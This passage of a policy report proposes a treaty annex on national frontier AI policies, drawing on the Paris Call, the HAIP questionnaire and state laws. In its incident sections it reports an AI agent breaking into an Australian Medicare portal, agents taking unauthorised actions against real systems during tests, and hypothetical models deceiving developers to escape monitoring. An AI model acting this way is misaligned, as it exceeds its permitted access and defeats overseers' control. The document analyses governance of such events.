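| Convention enters into force | First day of the month after a three-month wait | 1 April 2027 |
| Conference adopts its rules of procedure | Within 12 months, by consensus | By April 2028 |
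| First reports | Within two years of joining | By April 2029 |

Frontier developers release new models every few months, so the first reports could describe policies for models that nobody uses any more. The Conference has no fixed meeting schedule. The Council of Europe's Secretary General convenes it when necessary, or when a majority of the Parties or the Committee of Ministers asks. The Paris Parties meet every year, so they can regularly revise their rules.

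The drafters "strongly encourage" the Parties to invite countries that have signed but not ratified to share information about the steps they have taken. The signatories include Canada, Japan, Switzerland and the United States, so the Conference could ask the United States for a report before the Senate approves ratification.

Such a report might still have a large gap, because a federal state may limit its obligations to match its division of powers. Its central government then only has to inform its constituent states about matters within their control and encourage them to act. Some American rules on developers' safety frameworks are state laws, so a US report might omit them.

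China, by contrast, is absent because it is not eligible to sign. Only Council of Europe members, the EU and the eleven other states that took part in the negotiations may do so. Once the convention is in force, the Council of Europe may invite other countries to join, but only if every existing Party consents.

### A questionnaire for companies

The Group of Seven, a club of large advanced economies, launched the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and adopted a code of conduct with eleven actions for AI developers. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, turned the code into a questionnaire. The first version had 39 questions in seven sections, on topics ranging from how a company identifies risks to how it tells users that content is AI-generated. Fifty-seven countries support the process as members of a "friends group", but none has to answer a questionnaire about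 its own policies.

Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, studied the 24 reports that organisations had submitted by late November 2025. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* counts 25 in the first round. Sixteen of the 24 came from Japan or the United States. Bogen and colleagues also received 110 survey responses and interviewed developers, users and campaigners. They found that the questionnaire left companies a lot to decide for themselves:

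| What each company could decide | What the 24 organisations did |
|---|---|
| Length | Between 9 and 60 pages |
| Subject | 13 described the whole company, 10 combined company policies with specific models, and one concentrated on models |
| Point of view | 8 wrote as developers of AI and 6 as users of it, while the other 10 took mixed or other approaches |
| Use of links | About a third relied heavily on links to other documents |

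The shared questionnaire therefore did not produce comparable answers. A reader comparing how thoroughly two companies test their models may find that one describes a particular model and the other a general policy. A company can also change a page it linked to, after which nobody can tell what it originally reported.

The wording of the questions was part of the problem, because many asked whether an organisation did something. Companies could answer that they had a privacy policy without describing it. Most reports also did not separate what a company was already doing from what it planned to do. Companies described red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but rarely gave an error rate or a test score. Bogen and colleagues concluded that most answers were high-level and hard to verify.

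They also noticed that companies under intense public scrutiny, which had the resources to answer in detail, may give less detailed answers than smaller ones. Some developers of the most capable models pointed readers to their published policies and stayed vague about how these worked in practice. A treaty with open-ended questions could have the same problem, since the few states that host frontier developers have the most to report and perhaps the most reason to be vague.

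The looseness did let very different organisations take part, including three with fewer than ten employees. University of Tokyo researchers interviewed eleven participants and heard objections to their idea of scoring or ranking the reports. Although the questionnaire was voluntary and flexible, fewer than half of the 17 organisations that had helped to develop it submitted a report.

Companies that chose to take part also said the exercise helped them clarify who was responsible for what and find gaps in their procedures. Officials reported similar benefits after their first Paris transparency reports.

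Bogen and colleagues propose minimum expectations for the vaguest questions. A company would explain how it ranks risks, whether its safety teams are independent of its product teams, who decides in a high-risk situation, and when in development each check takes place. It would also state whether its claims had been audited and, if so, by whom, when, and with what result. This comes close to a voluntary Katowice list for developers. The researchers warn that asking for too much detail could put off smaller companies.

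Their proposal would work just as well for governments. A ministry that is asked whether it requires developers to report serious incidents can just answer "yes". If it instead had to say which agency receives the reports, how many arrived last year and what the agency did about them, a one-word answer would look evasive.

The second version of the questionnaire, which the OECD launched on 28 May 2026, fixes one of these faults by including different questions for companies that develop models, build applications or use other companies' systems. More than 50 organisations have promised to complete it, according to OECD (2026). They include Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, but also a preparatory school and the Paris transport operator. Wide participation may spread good habits, but it adds little to what governments know about frontier models.

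The OECD (2026) says in a press release about the launch that participants "provide comparable information on their AI practices". The first round of reports hardly supports that claim. The second may, and the OECD's next review, which will cover reports received by 1 September 2026, should show whether it does.

### The Paris Call

The declaration that President Emmanuel Macron's guests agreed on 9 November 2026 goes further on format. In the Dutch government's published version, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations "in a standardized format to ensure comparability". They also plan a public repository that could hold testing protocols, risk assessments and stress-test results.

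If the signatories carry this out, it could become the closest thing in AI to the climate system's common tables. But they haven't yet agreed on a format or a deadline, and each can decide which findings are too sensitive to publish. A standard format would let readers find two developers' results quickly, but without agreed tests those results might measure different things.

Most of the disclosure commitments in the Paris Call apply to companies. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promise to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use.

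Governments promise less in their separate commitments. They commit to offer whistleblowers safe and confidential channels, and they "recognize the need" for laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage. All the signatories recognise the value of sharing timely information about serious incidents and of exploring whether a mechanism for cooperating on them would help. A government that signs never has to describe its own policy on frontier AI, so other countries have no way to check, for example, whether its whistleblower channel exists.

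It is hard to establish who signed what, because the published versions of the Paris call differ in both signatories and wording. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch list, published the following day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI, which is on the Canadian list. According to the Canadian page, the statement remains open to new endorsements. In the Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories agree that results are urgently needed in "verification", transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Canadian text does not contain the word "verification". Such discrepancies are harmless in a political declaration, but a treaty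 needs one authentic text and an official who keeps the list of members.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration. The United States did not sign either, although its Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak, and it contains no shared limits on risk.

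### Plans for 2027

Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20, which it will chair in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office named the plan the Manchester Compact and said it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain has not yet specified whether governments or companies would make the disclosures, or what the disclosures must contain.

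The G20 is an attractive forum because the United States and China both belong to it. But the group works by consensus, so either country could strike out a reporting duty.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise the evidence on AI, and a yearly dialogue in which the governments of all UN members can discuss how to govern it. Neither body collects national reports. The panel's current task is to review research, and does not include writing assessment methods for officials.

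On 23 November 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Parties to the Paris Agreement took three years after its adoption to agree on the Katowice list, and three more to agree on the tables. If governments finish an AI framework in one year, they will probably have to leave its content rules for later. The most useful thing it could then include is a clause that lets a later meeting specify what national reports must cover, and that uses the word "information" or "content", not only "format".

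### The United States and China

The American government supports some scrutiny of frontier models. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for federal experts to evaluate them for national security risks, in partnership with developers. But it rejects international control, as an American official told the UN Security Council in September 2025. Bloomberg reported that President Donald Trump told foreign leaders in November 2026 that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", while accepting that AI's "bad elements" need careful management.

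China's position on institutions is almost the opposite. Its own action plan, also from July 2025, supports a central role for the UN and calls for systems to test AI risks and share information about threats, but it does not propose that governments report to a common standard. China may well take the same position on AI as it did in the climate talks, where it accepted reporting rules but opposed comparing pledges.

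A content rule should partly avoid Washington's objection because it regulates no developer, and Beijing's because it leaves each government's policy alone. Either government could still refuse to let foreign reviewers question its answers. For now, none of these agreements requires the United States or China, which host most frontier developers, to tell other countries how they govern those developers.

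## Which elements could a treaty require in national frontier AI policies?

A treaty could let each state set its own frontier AI policy but require it to describe that policy under a fixed list of headings, much as Annex I to the Katowice decision does for climate pledges. The headings could cover which models the policy applies to, who enforces it, what would stop a release and how the state counts incidents. They would need neutral wording, because asking how a state licenses developers suggests that it ought to license them.

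California already uses this design for companies. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) applies most of its duties to developers that earn more than 500 million dollars a year and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside assessors and cybersecurity. Each developer chooses its own thresholds but must then comply with its framework. A treaty could apply the same design to governments.

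### Four tests for an entry

Drafters could put each proposed entry through four tests:

- **Could two states with opposed policies both answer it truthfully?** "How does the state license frontier developers?" fails, because a government that does not license them has nothing to report. "Does a developer need permission to release a model, and if so, on what conditions?" passes.
- **Does it assume a duty that the treaty has not imposed?** "What is the fine for reporting an incident late?" presupposes both a reporting duty and a fine. Adding "if any" usually solves the problem.
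- **Can anyone check the answer?** Any government can call its regulator well resourced. A figure for staff is better, because a journalist can compare it with the published budget.
- **Can the state answer without revealing dangerous or secret information?** A government can safely publish how many unrepaired security flaws it knows about, but a list of them would help attackers.

The tests sometimes conflict. Exact numbers are the easiest answers to check, but they are also the most likely to be secret, and a state may have to place new duties on companies to collect them.

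The first two tests work only if "none" is an acceptable answer, and that answer is also informative. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the rules of 19 countries and the European Union, none of which hosts a frontier developer. Of its 105 records on serious incident reporting, 78 confirm that no rule exists. Researchers had to read a good deal of law to establish this, but a treaty could get the same information directly from governments.

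### An illustrative annex

The annex below is only an illustration. No government has proposed it, though most of its entries adapt existing laws, codes or proposals.

| Heading | What each state would provide |
|---|---|
| Scope | Which developers and models the policy covers, on what criterion, and what it excludes and why |
| Time frame | When the policy took effect, when the state will next review it, and what would bring the review forward |
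| Authority | The responsible body, if any, and its legal powers, staff and budget |
| Risk assessment | The methods, who applies them, at what stage, and who sees the results |
| Stop conditions | The conditions under which the state or a developer would halt development or release, and who decides, or a statement that there are none |
| Internal use | How the policy treats models that companies use themselves but have not released |
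| Incidents | What counts as a reportable incident, who reports it to whom, the deadline, the consequence of not reporting, and the number of reports received in the past year |
| Adequacy | Why the state considers its policy adequate, and what would happen if every state with frontier developers did the same |

Under every heading, the state would say whether its measures are binding or voluntary. It would mark anything it withheld, and could put sensitive details in a restricted annex. California requires developers that redact a published framework to describe what they removed and why, and to keep the full text for five years. A treaty could copy the five-year rule so that a later review team or government could still see the full text.

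### How each entry fares

**Scope** passes the test of opposed policies because a state can define coverage by computing power, by revenue or with a list of companies. Outsiders can check much of what a state says about scope. For example, Schwab and colleagues used published estimates of training compute to conclude that Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada fall below California's threshold. Any threshold will become outdated, and from January 2027 a Californian department must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions.

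**Time frame** is the easiest entry to write. Its provision for early review comes from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which requires large developers to renew a disclosure statement every two years, or sooner if a model changes owner or the information materially changes.

The **authority** element is most useful when it shows what powers a body has. Eleven of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have created a body to evaluate AI models, but only the European AI Office can act on what an evaluation finds. A state that named its institute without listing its powers would therefore mislead readers. Outsiders can check these facts. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a study led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, used public information to assess 24 countries. Its 130 detailed indicators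 include whether a regulator has statutory powers and whether AI governance has a dedicated budget. The budget entry could also cover who pays. New York, for example, will charge the cost of its new office to the developers it oversees.

The **risk assessment** entry, like California's list, leaves the methods to whoever writes the policy. It only requires a description, though a treaty could go further and fix the steps of an assessment. The entry says "who applies them" because many policies let developers assess themselves, so "which independent body applies them" would fail the second test. The stage also varies. California requires developers to publish summaries of their assessments when they release a model, while *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for national and international institutions, would begin with assessments before large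 training runs.

**Stop conditions** come from the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Its signatories, including Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Governments have been less specific. Schwab and colleagues found 127 prohibitions on AI, none of which defines a level of capability at which it takes effect. Most states would therefore have to write "none" for this element or cite company promises.

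**Internal use** needs its own heading because a company may use its most capable model for months before releasing it. California requires large developers to send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. The summaries are confidential, but the entry passes the fourth test because a state would report only whether it receives them.

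**Incidents** is the longest entry because a reporting duty has several parts. Schwab and colleagues list four: someone to report to, an event that triggers the report, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. They argue that the duty is unenforceable in practice if any of these is missing. Of the 27 reporting provisions they found, only three have both a deadline and a consequence. The entry covers only reports received, because counting every incident would require a state to force companies to disclose them, and the treaty has not imposed that duty.

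**Adequacy** is the hardest entry to check. It adapts the Katowice heading on fairness and the proposal by Winkler and colleagues that governments test their own arguments by applying them to everyone. That test can expose a bad argument but cannot show that a policy is good enough.

### The annex filled in for two states

Imagine two countries with frontier developers. Norland licenses them, while Marovia relies on voluntary commitments.

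| Heading | Norland | Marovia |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Binding. All models above 10^26 operations, from three developers. Excludes military models, which the defence ministry oversees. | Voluntary. Five developers that signed a declaration in 2025. Two others have not signed. |
| Time frame | In force since March 2026. Review in March 2028, or earlier after a fatal incident. | No end date and no planned review |
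| Authority | A licensing agency that can refuse or withdraw a licence and enter premises. 140 staff, 30 million dollars a year. | An office in the economy ministry that can request information but not demand it. 12 staff, 3 million dollars a year. |
| Risk assessment | Before release, developers run the tests in the agency's manual, and the agency repeats some of them. | Each developer chooses its methods. Four of the five use an outside assessor. The office receives summaries. |
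| Stop conditions | The agency refuses a licence if a model gives expert-level help with biological weapons in its tests. Four applications so far, no refusals. | None in law. All five signatories say they would not release a model above their own thresholds. |
| Internal use | None. The licence applies only to release. | Signatories promise a risk summary every three months. Three of the five sent one last quarter. |
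| Incidents | Binding. Death, serious injury or damage above 10 million dollars. Report to the agency within 72 hours or pay a fine. Two reports last year. | Voluntary. Any unauthorised access to an outside system, even without harm. Report to the office within 15 days. No penalty. 31 reports last year. |
| Adequacy | No model reaches the public unchecked. If every host state did the same, developers could not avoid the check by moving. | Companies can improve safeguards faster than parliament can change a law. If every host state did the same, most developers would follow good practice. |

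Unlike Marovia, Norland licenses developers, and it is stricter about releases but not about everything. It has no rule for a dangerous model that a company keeps for its own use, and it does not require anyone to report a break-in that causes little damage. Marovia's policy covers both, as long as the developer has signed the declaration and keeps its promise.

Critics can also use the entries to question each country's policy. Marovia argues that most developers would follow good practice, but its own scope entry shows that two of its seven developers have not signed, and two of the five that have signed did not send their latest risk summary. Norland's agency has never refused a licence, and a member of parliament could ask whether that is because the models were safe or because the agency is reluctant to refuse.

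Readers could easily misuse the incident counts. Marovia counts harmless break-ins and Norland does not, so Marovia's 31 reports against Norland's two do not mean that Marovia is more dangerous. A government that feared the comparison could lower its count by narrowing its definition of an incident. The EU's code of practice addresses a similar fear among companies by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes. A treaty could include the same provision for states.

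### Where an entry starts to dictate policy

Small changes in wording would turn several of these questions into instructions. If the treaty barred states from answering "none" under stop conditions, Marovia would have to adopt a legal limit. If every state had to count incidents by Norland's definition, Marovia's office would need a damage estimate for each incident, which it has no power to demand. Setting a minimum number of staff would also be a rule about policy.

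Even the present wording is not perfectly neutral. Marovia could fairly complain that a heading on stop conditions implies that a proper policy has some. It may write "none in law", but it has to do so publicly, beside Norland's answer. A content rule is meant to create some pressure of this kind, and governments that called the comparison of climate pledges intrusive would no doubt notice it here.

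The headings also favour governments that worry mainly about risk. Schwab and colleagues point out that much national AI policy aims to secure a fair share of the benefits, through access to computing power, skills and models that work in local languages, and that many governments find this more pressing than risk. Those governments would probably want headings on these subjects, just as developing countries wanted climate finance in the guidance on NDCs. Adding one or two could win support, but a list that covered all of AI policy would make the entries on frontier models hard to find.

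### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's Medicare health scheme. OpenAI was using the agent internally to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent retrieved public and non-public data, though OpenAI later found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI took "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

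Documents tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in order, show three separate delays:

| Delay | Length | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach on 19 June to OpenAI's internal record of it, by 12 August | Up to 54 days | A duty to monitor agents in internal use |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia on 10 September | At least 29 days | A deadline for telling the affected government |
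| From the email to word reaching the Prime Minister's office | 9 days | A staffed contact point |

A reporting deadline would have shortened only the middle delay. If OpenAI had recorded the breach on 12 August and reported it within 72 hours, the Prime Minister's office would have learned of it 66 days after the break-in instead of 92. Most of those 66 days passed before the company reviewed "billions" of test and training runs and noticed what its agent had done. This is a strong argument for a separate heading on internal use.

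The last delay exposes a gap in the illustrative annex. OpenAI wrote to an inbox meant for security tips from the public, and staff found the message almost 36 hours later. New York's law requires each large developer to name three contacts for official inquiries. A treaty could similarly require each state to name a contact point for urgent reports from abroad. Adding this entry to the annex would create a small duty to staff the contact point, but hardly any government could object to it on principle.

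American state law would not have filled the gap. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's law allows 72 hours and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. But both reports go to a state office. California's office may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, and the law does not mention foreign governments. New York's office may choose to inform "other governmental entities". So the incidents entry should also cover whether, and how quickly, one country tells another that a model has affected it.

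### Would the breach have counted as an incident?

On the published facts, the Medicare breach was probably not a critical safety incident under either state's law, since most of the definition depends on death, injury or very large losses. Few readers would see this from a summary of the law. A treaty could make definitions easier to compare by listing some standard events and having each state say which of them a developer must report. This is how the answers would look for California, and New York uses the same definition:

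| Event | Must the developer report it? |
|---|---|
| An agent breaks into a foreign government's portal and copies files. Nobody is hurt. | No, unless it also deceived its developer in a way that shows a much higher risk of catastrophe |
| A thief copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Nobody is hurt. | No |
| A developer loses control of a model, and somebody dies as a result. | Yes |
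| In ordinary use, a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that shows a much higher risk of catastrophe. | Yes |
| A model does the same in a test designed to provoke it. | No |

These questions do well on all four tests. States with opposite policies can answer them, "no" is acceptable, a lawyer can check the answers against the statute, and the events are hypothetical. They also require no data from companies.

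The events would have to include some that have caused no harm, because most official definitions start from harm that has already happened, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) explains. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, argue that this is too late for some events. A developer may see that its model has helped someone with a biological weapon but be unable to see what that person does next. The World Health Organization's rules deal with a similar problem by making governments report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues would treat three AI events in the same way: help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights and a developer's loss of control of its model.

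Their own results also show the limits of definitions. When they applied eight criteria to ten cases, five would call for an international response and two for an alert. The criteria excluded the other three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. Some harms do not consist of incidents. About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed signs linked to psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, according to OpenAI figures that the researchers cite. No single conversation would meet a threshold for serious harm, so a yearly count of incidents could be zero while the problem grew. The researchers suggest watching for abnormal changes in the rate instead, which would first require companies to agree on what they are measuring.

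### Incidents during tests

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people during capability tests. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute recorded 19 such events in ten test runs.

These cases suggest two changes to the annex. The incident count should include events that a government's own testers cause. Otherwise the UK could report every unauthorised action by a company's agent and omit the 19 that happened in its own institute's tests. The risk assessment entry should also cover how testers keep models away from real systems, because a duty to test more creates more chances for this kind of accident. A government can describe its containment rules in general terms without publishing the weaknesses of a particular test system.

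Counts of this kind are still rare. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), only the EU and California required companies to report AI incidents as of May 2026, and the EU's reports go to different bodies that have no duty to combine or publish them. California will publish anonymised figures every year from 2027, and New York from 2028. The World Internet Conference judged that only about a quarter of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Many countries would therefore first answer the incidents entry with "none" or "not known".

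### Reports that go out of date

A report every two years is reasonable even though developers release new models every few months, because the annex describes a state's policy, and policies change more slowly than models. If Marovia had to update its report at every release, and its seven developers each released four models a year, it would file 28 updates a year, most of them with nothing new about the policy.

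It would make more sense to tie updates to particular events. The EU's code of practice does this for companies, which must assess risks before major decisions such as a new release or a significant update, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. For states, the events could be:

- a change in the law, its thresholds or the authority's powers
- a developer starting to train its first model above the threshold
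- an incident that affects another country.

California gives developers 30 days to publish and justify a material change to their safety frameworks, and a treaty could give states the same period for policy changes. Incidents need a faster procedure. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the EU code gives companies 2 to 15 days to file a first report, depending on severity, then requires updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A government could send the affected country a short notice on a similar schedule and explain the causes later.

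Countries should also review their policy entries after an incident. Within months of the Medicare breach, Australia had set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and its government had a stronger case for the AI safety law it wants to introduce in 2027. If countries updated these entries only every two years, others might have waited until 2028 for an official account of Australia's changes.

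Requiring updates after specified events works better than a general duty to report "material" changes, because that duty would let each government decide what was material. The requirement still depends on governments noticing the events and admitting them. A full report every two years would still help catch missed updates.

### States without frontier developers

Most states have no frontier developer to report on. A treaty without the United States and China would collect many reports but miss nearly all the developers it was meant to cover. Changing the treaty's wording can't solve that problem. Both governments may accept the annex more easily than a common rule on developers, but it would be much less useful if either stayed out.

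Other states still have something to report. Australia hosted neither the developer nor the agent that broke into its portal, and it needed a contact point more than stop conditions. Schwab and colleagues also found that states without frontier developers mostly regulate the companies that use models, through existing financial, privacy or online safety regulators. This leaves gaps that an entry could reveal. For example, a duty to report fraud does not cover a model that fails without causing fraud.

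Lighter duties for these states could cover the responsible authority, a contact point, the rules on incidents, and any conditions the government sets when it buys AI systems. Japan, for example, has guidelines on what evidence suppliers must provide. If several large economies published similar conditions, developers abroad would have a reason to meet them.

Whether a state qualifies for the lighter duties should depend on what developers in its territory are training, not on its membership of a group. A state would owe the full annex once a developer there began training a model above an agreed size. California similarly treats a company as a "frontier developer" once it starts training a model above a set size. The treaty threshold would determine only who has to report, so each state could still choose a different one for its own law. But treaty members would need to revise it regularly,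 or it would soon cover models that were no longer at the frontier.

### Box-ticking and false comfort

Governments can fill in a form without doing much else. Schwab and colleagues found that 16 of their 20 jurisdictions had some provision in at least three of the four areas they studied: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. A checklist would make this coverage look better than it is, because only 22 per cent of the provisions are in binding law and no jurisdiction outside the EU requires developers to have their models evaluated. The annex partly addresses this by requiring states to label each measure as binding or voluntary and to give powers, deadlines and numbers. A ministry can still write evasive answers, but it is hard to disguise a weak measure when the entry has to say "12 staff" or "no penalty".

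Governments might also adopt weak measures just to avoid writing "none". Marovia could pass a law under which its economy minister "may consider" stopping a dangerous release, and cite it under stop conditions. The number of times the minister had used the power would show how little effect the law had, although a count of zero could also mean that no dangerous model had appeared.

A more serious objection is that even honest and complete answers could give false comfort. Norland's report would show a large agency, a published manual and a clear rule against models that help with biological weapons, but none of this establishes that the agency's tests would detect such a model. Citizens might worry less about frontier AI because their government had filed an impressive report, and ministers might cite the report as a reason not to negotiate actual limits.

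Better wording would not remove this risk, and a headline compliance rate would add to it. The treaty's secretariat could instead publish states' answers side by side, starting with the totals that reflect worst on states, such as how many states with frontier developers have no legal power to stop a release and how many have policies that do not cover models used internally.
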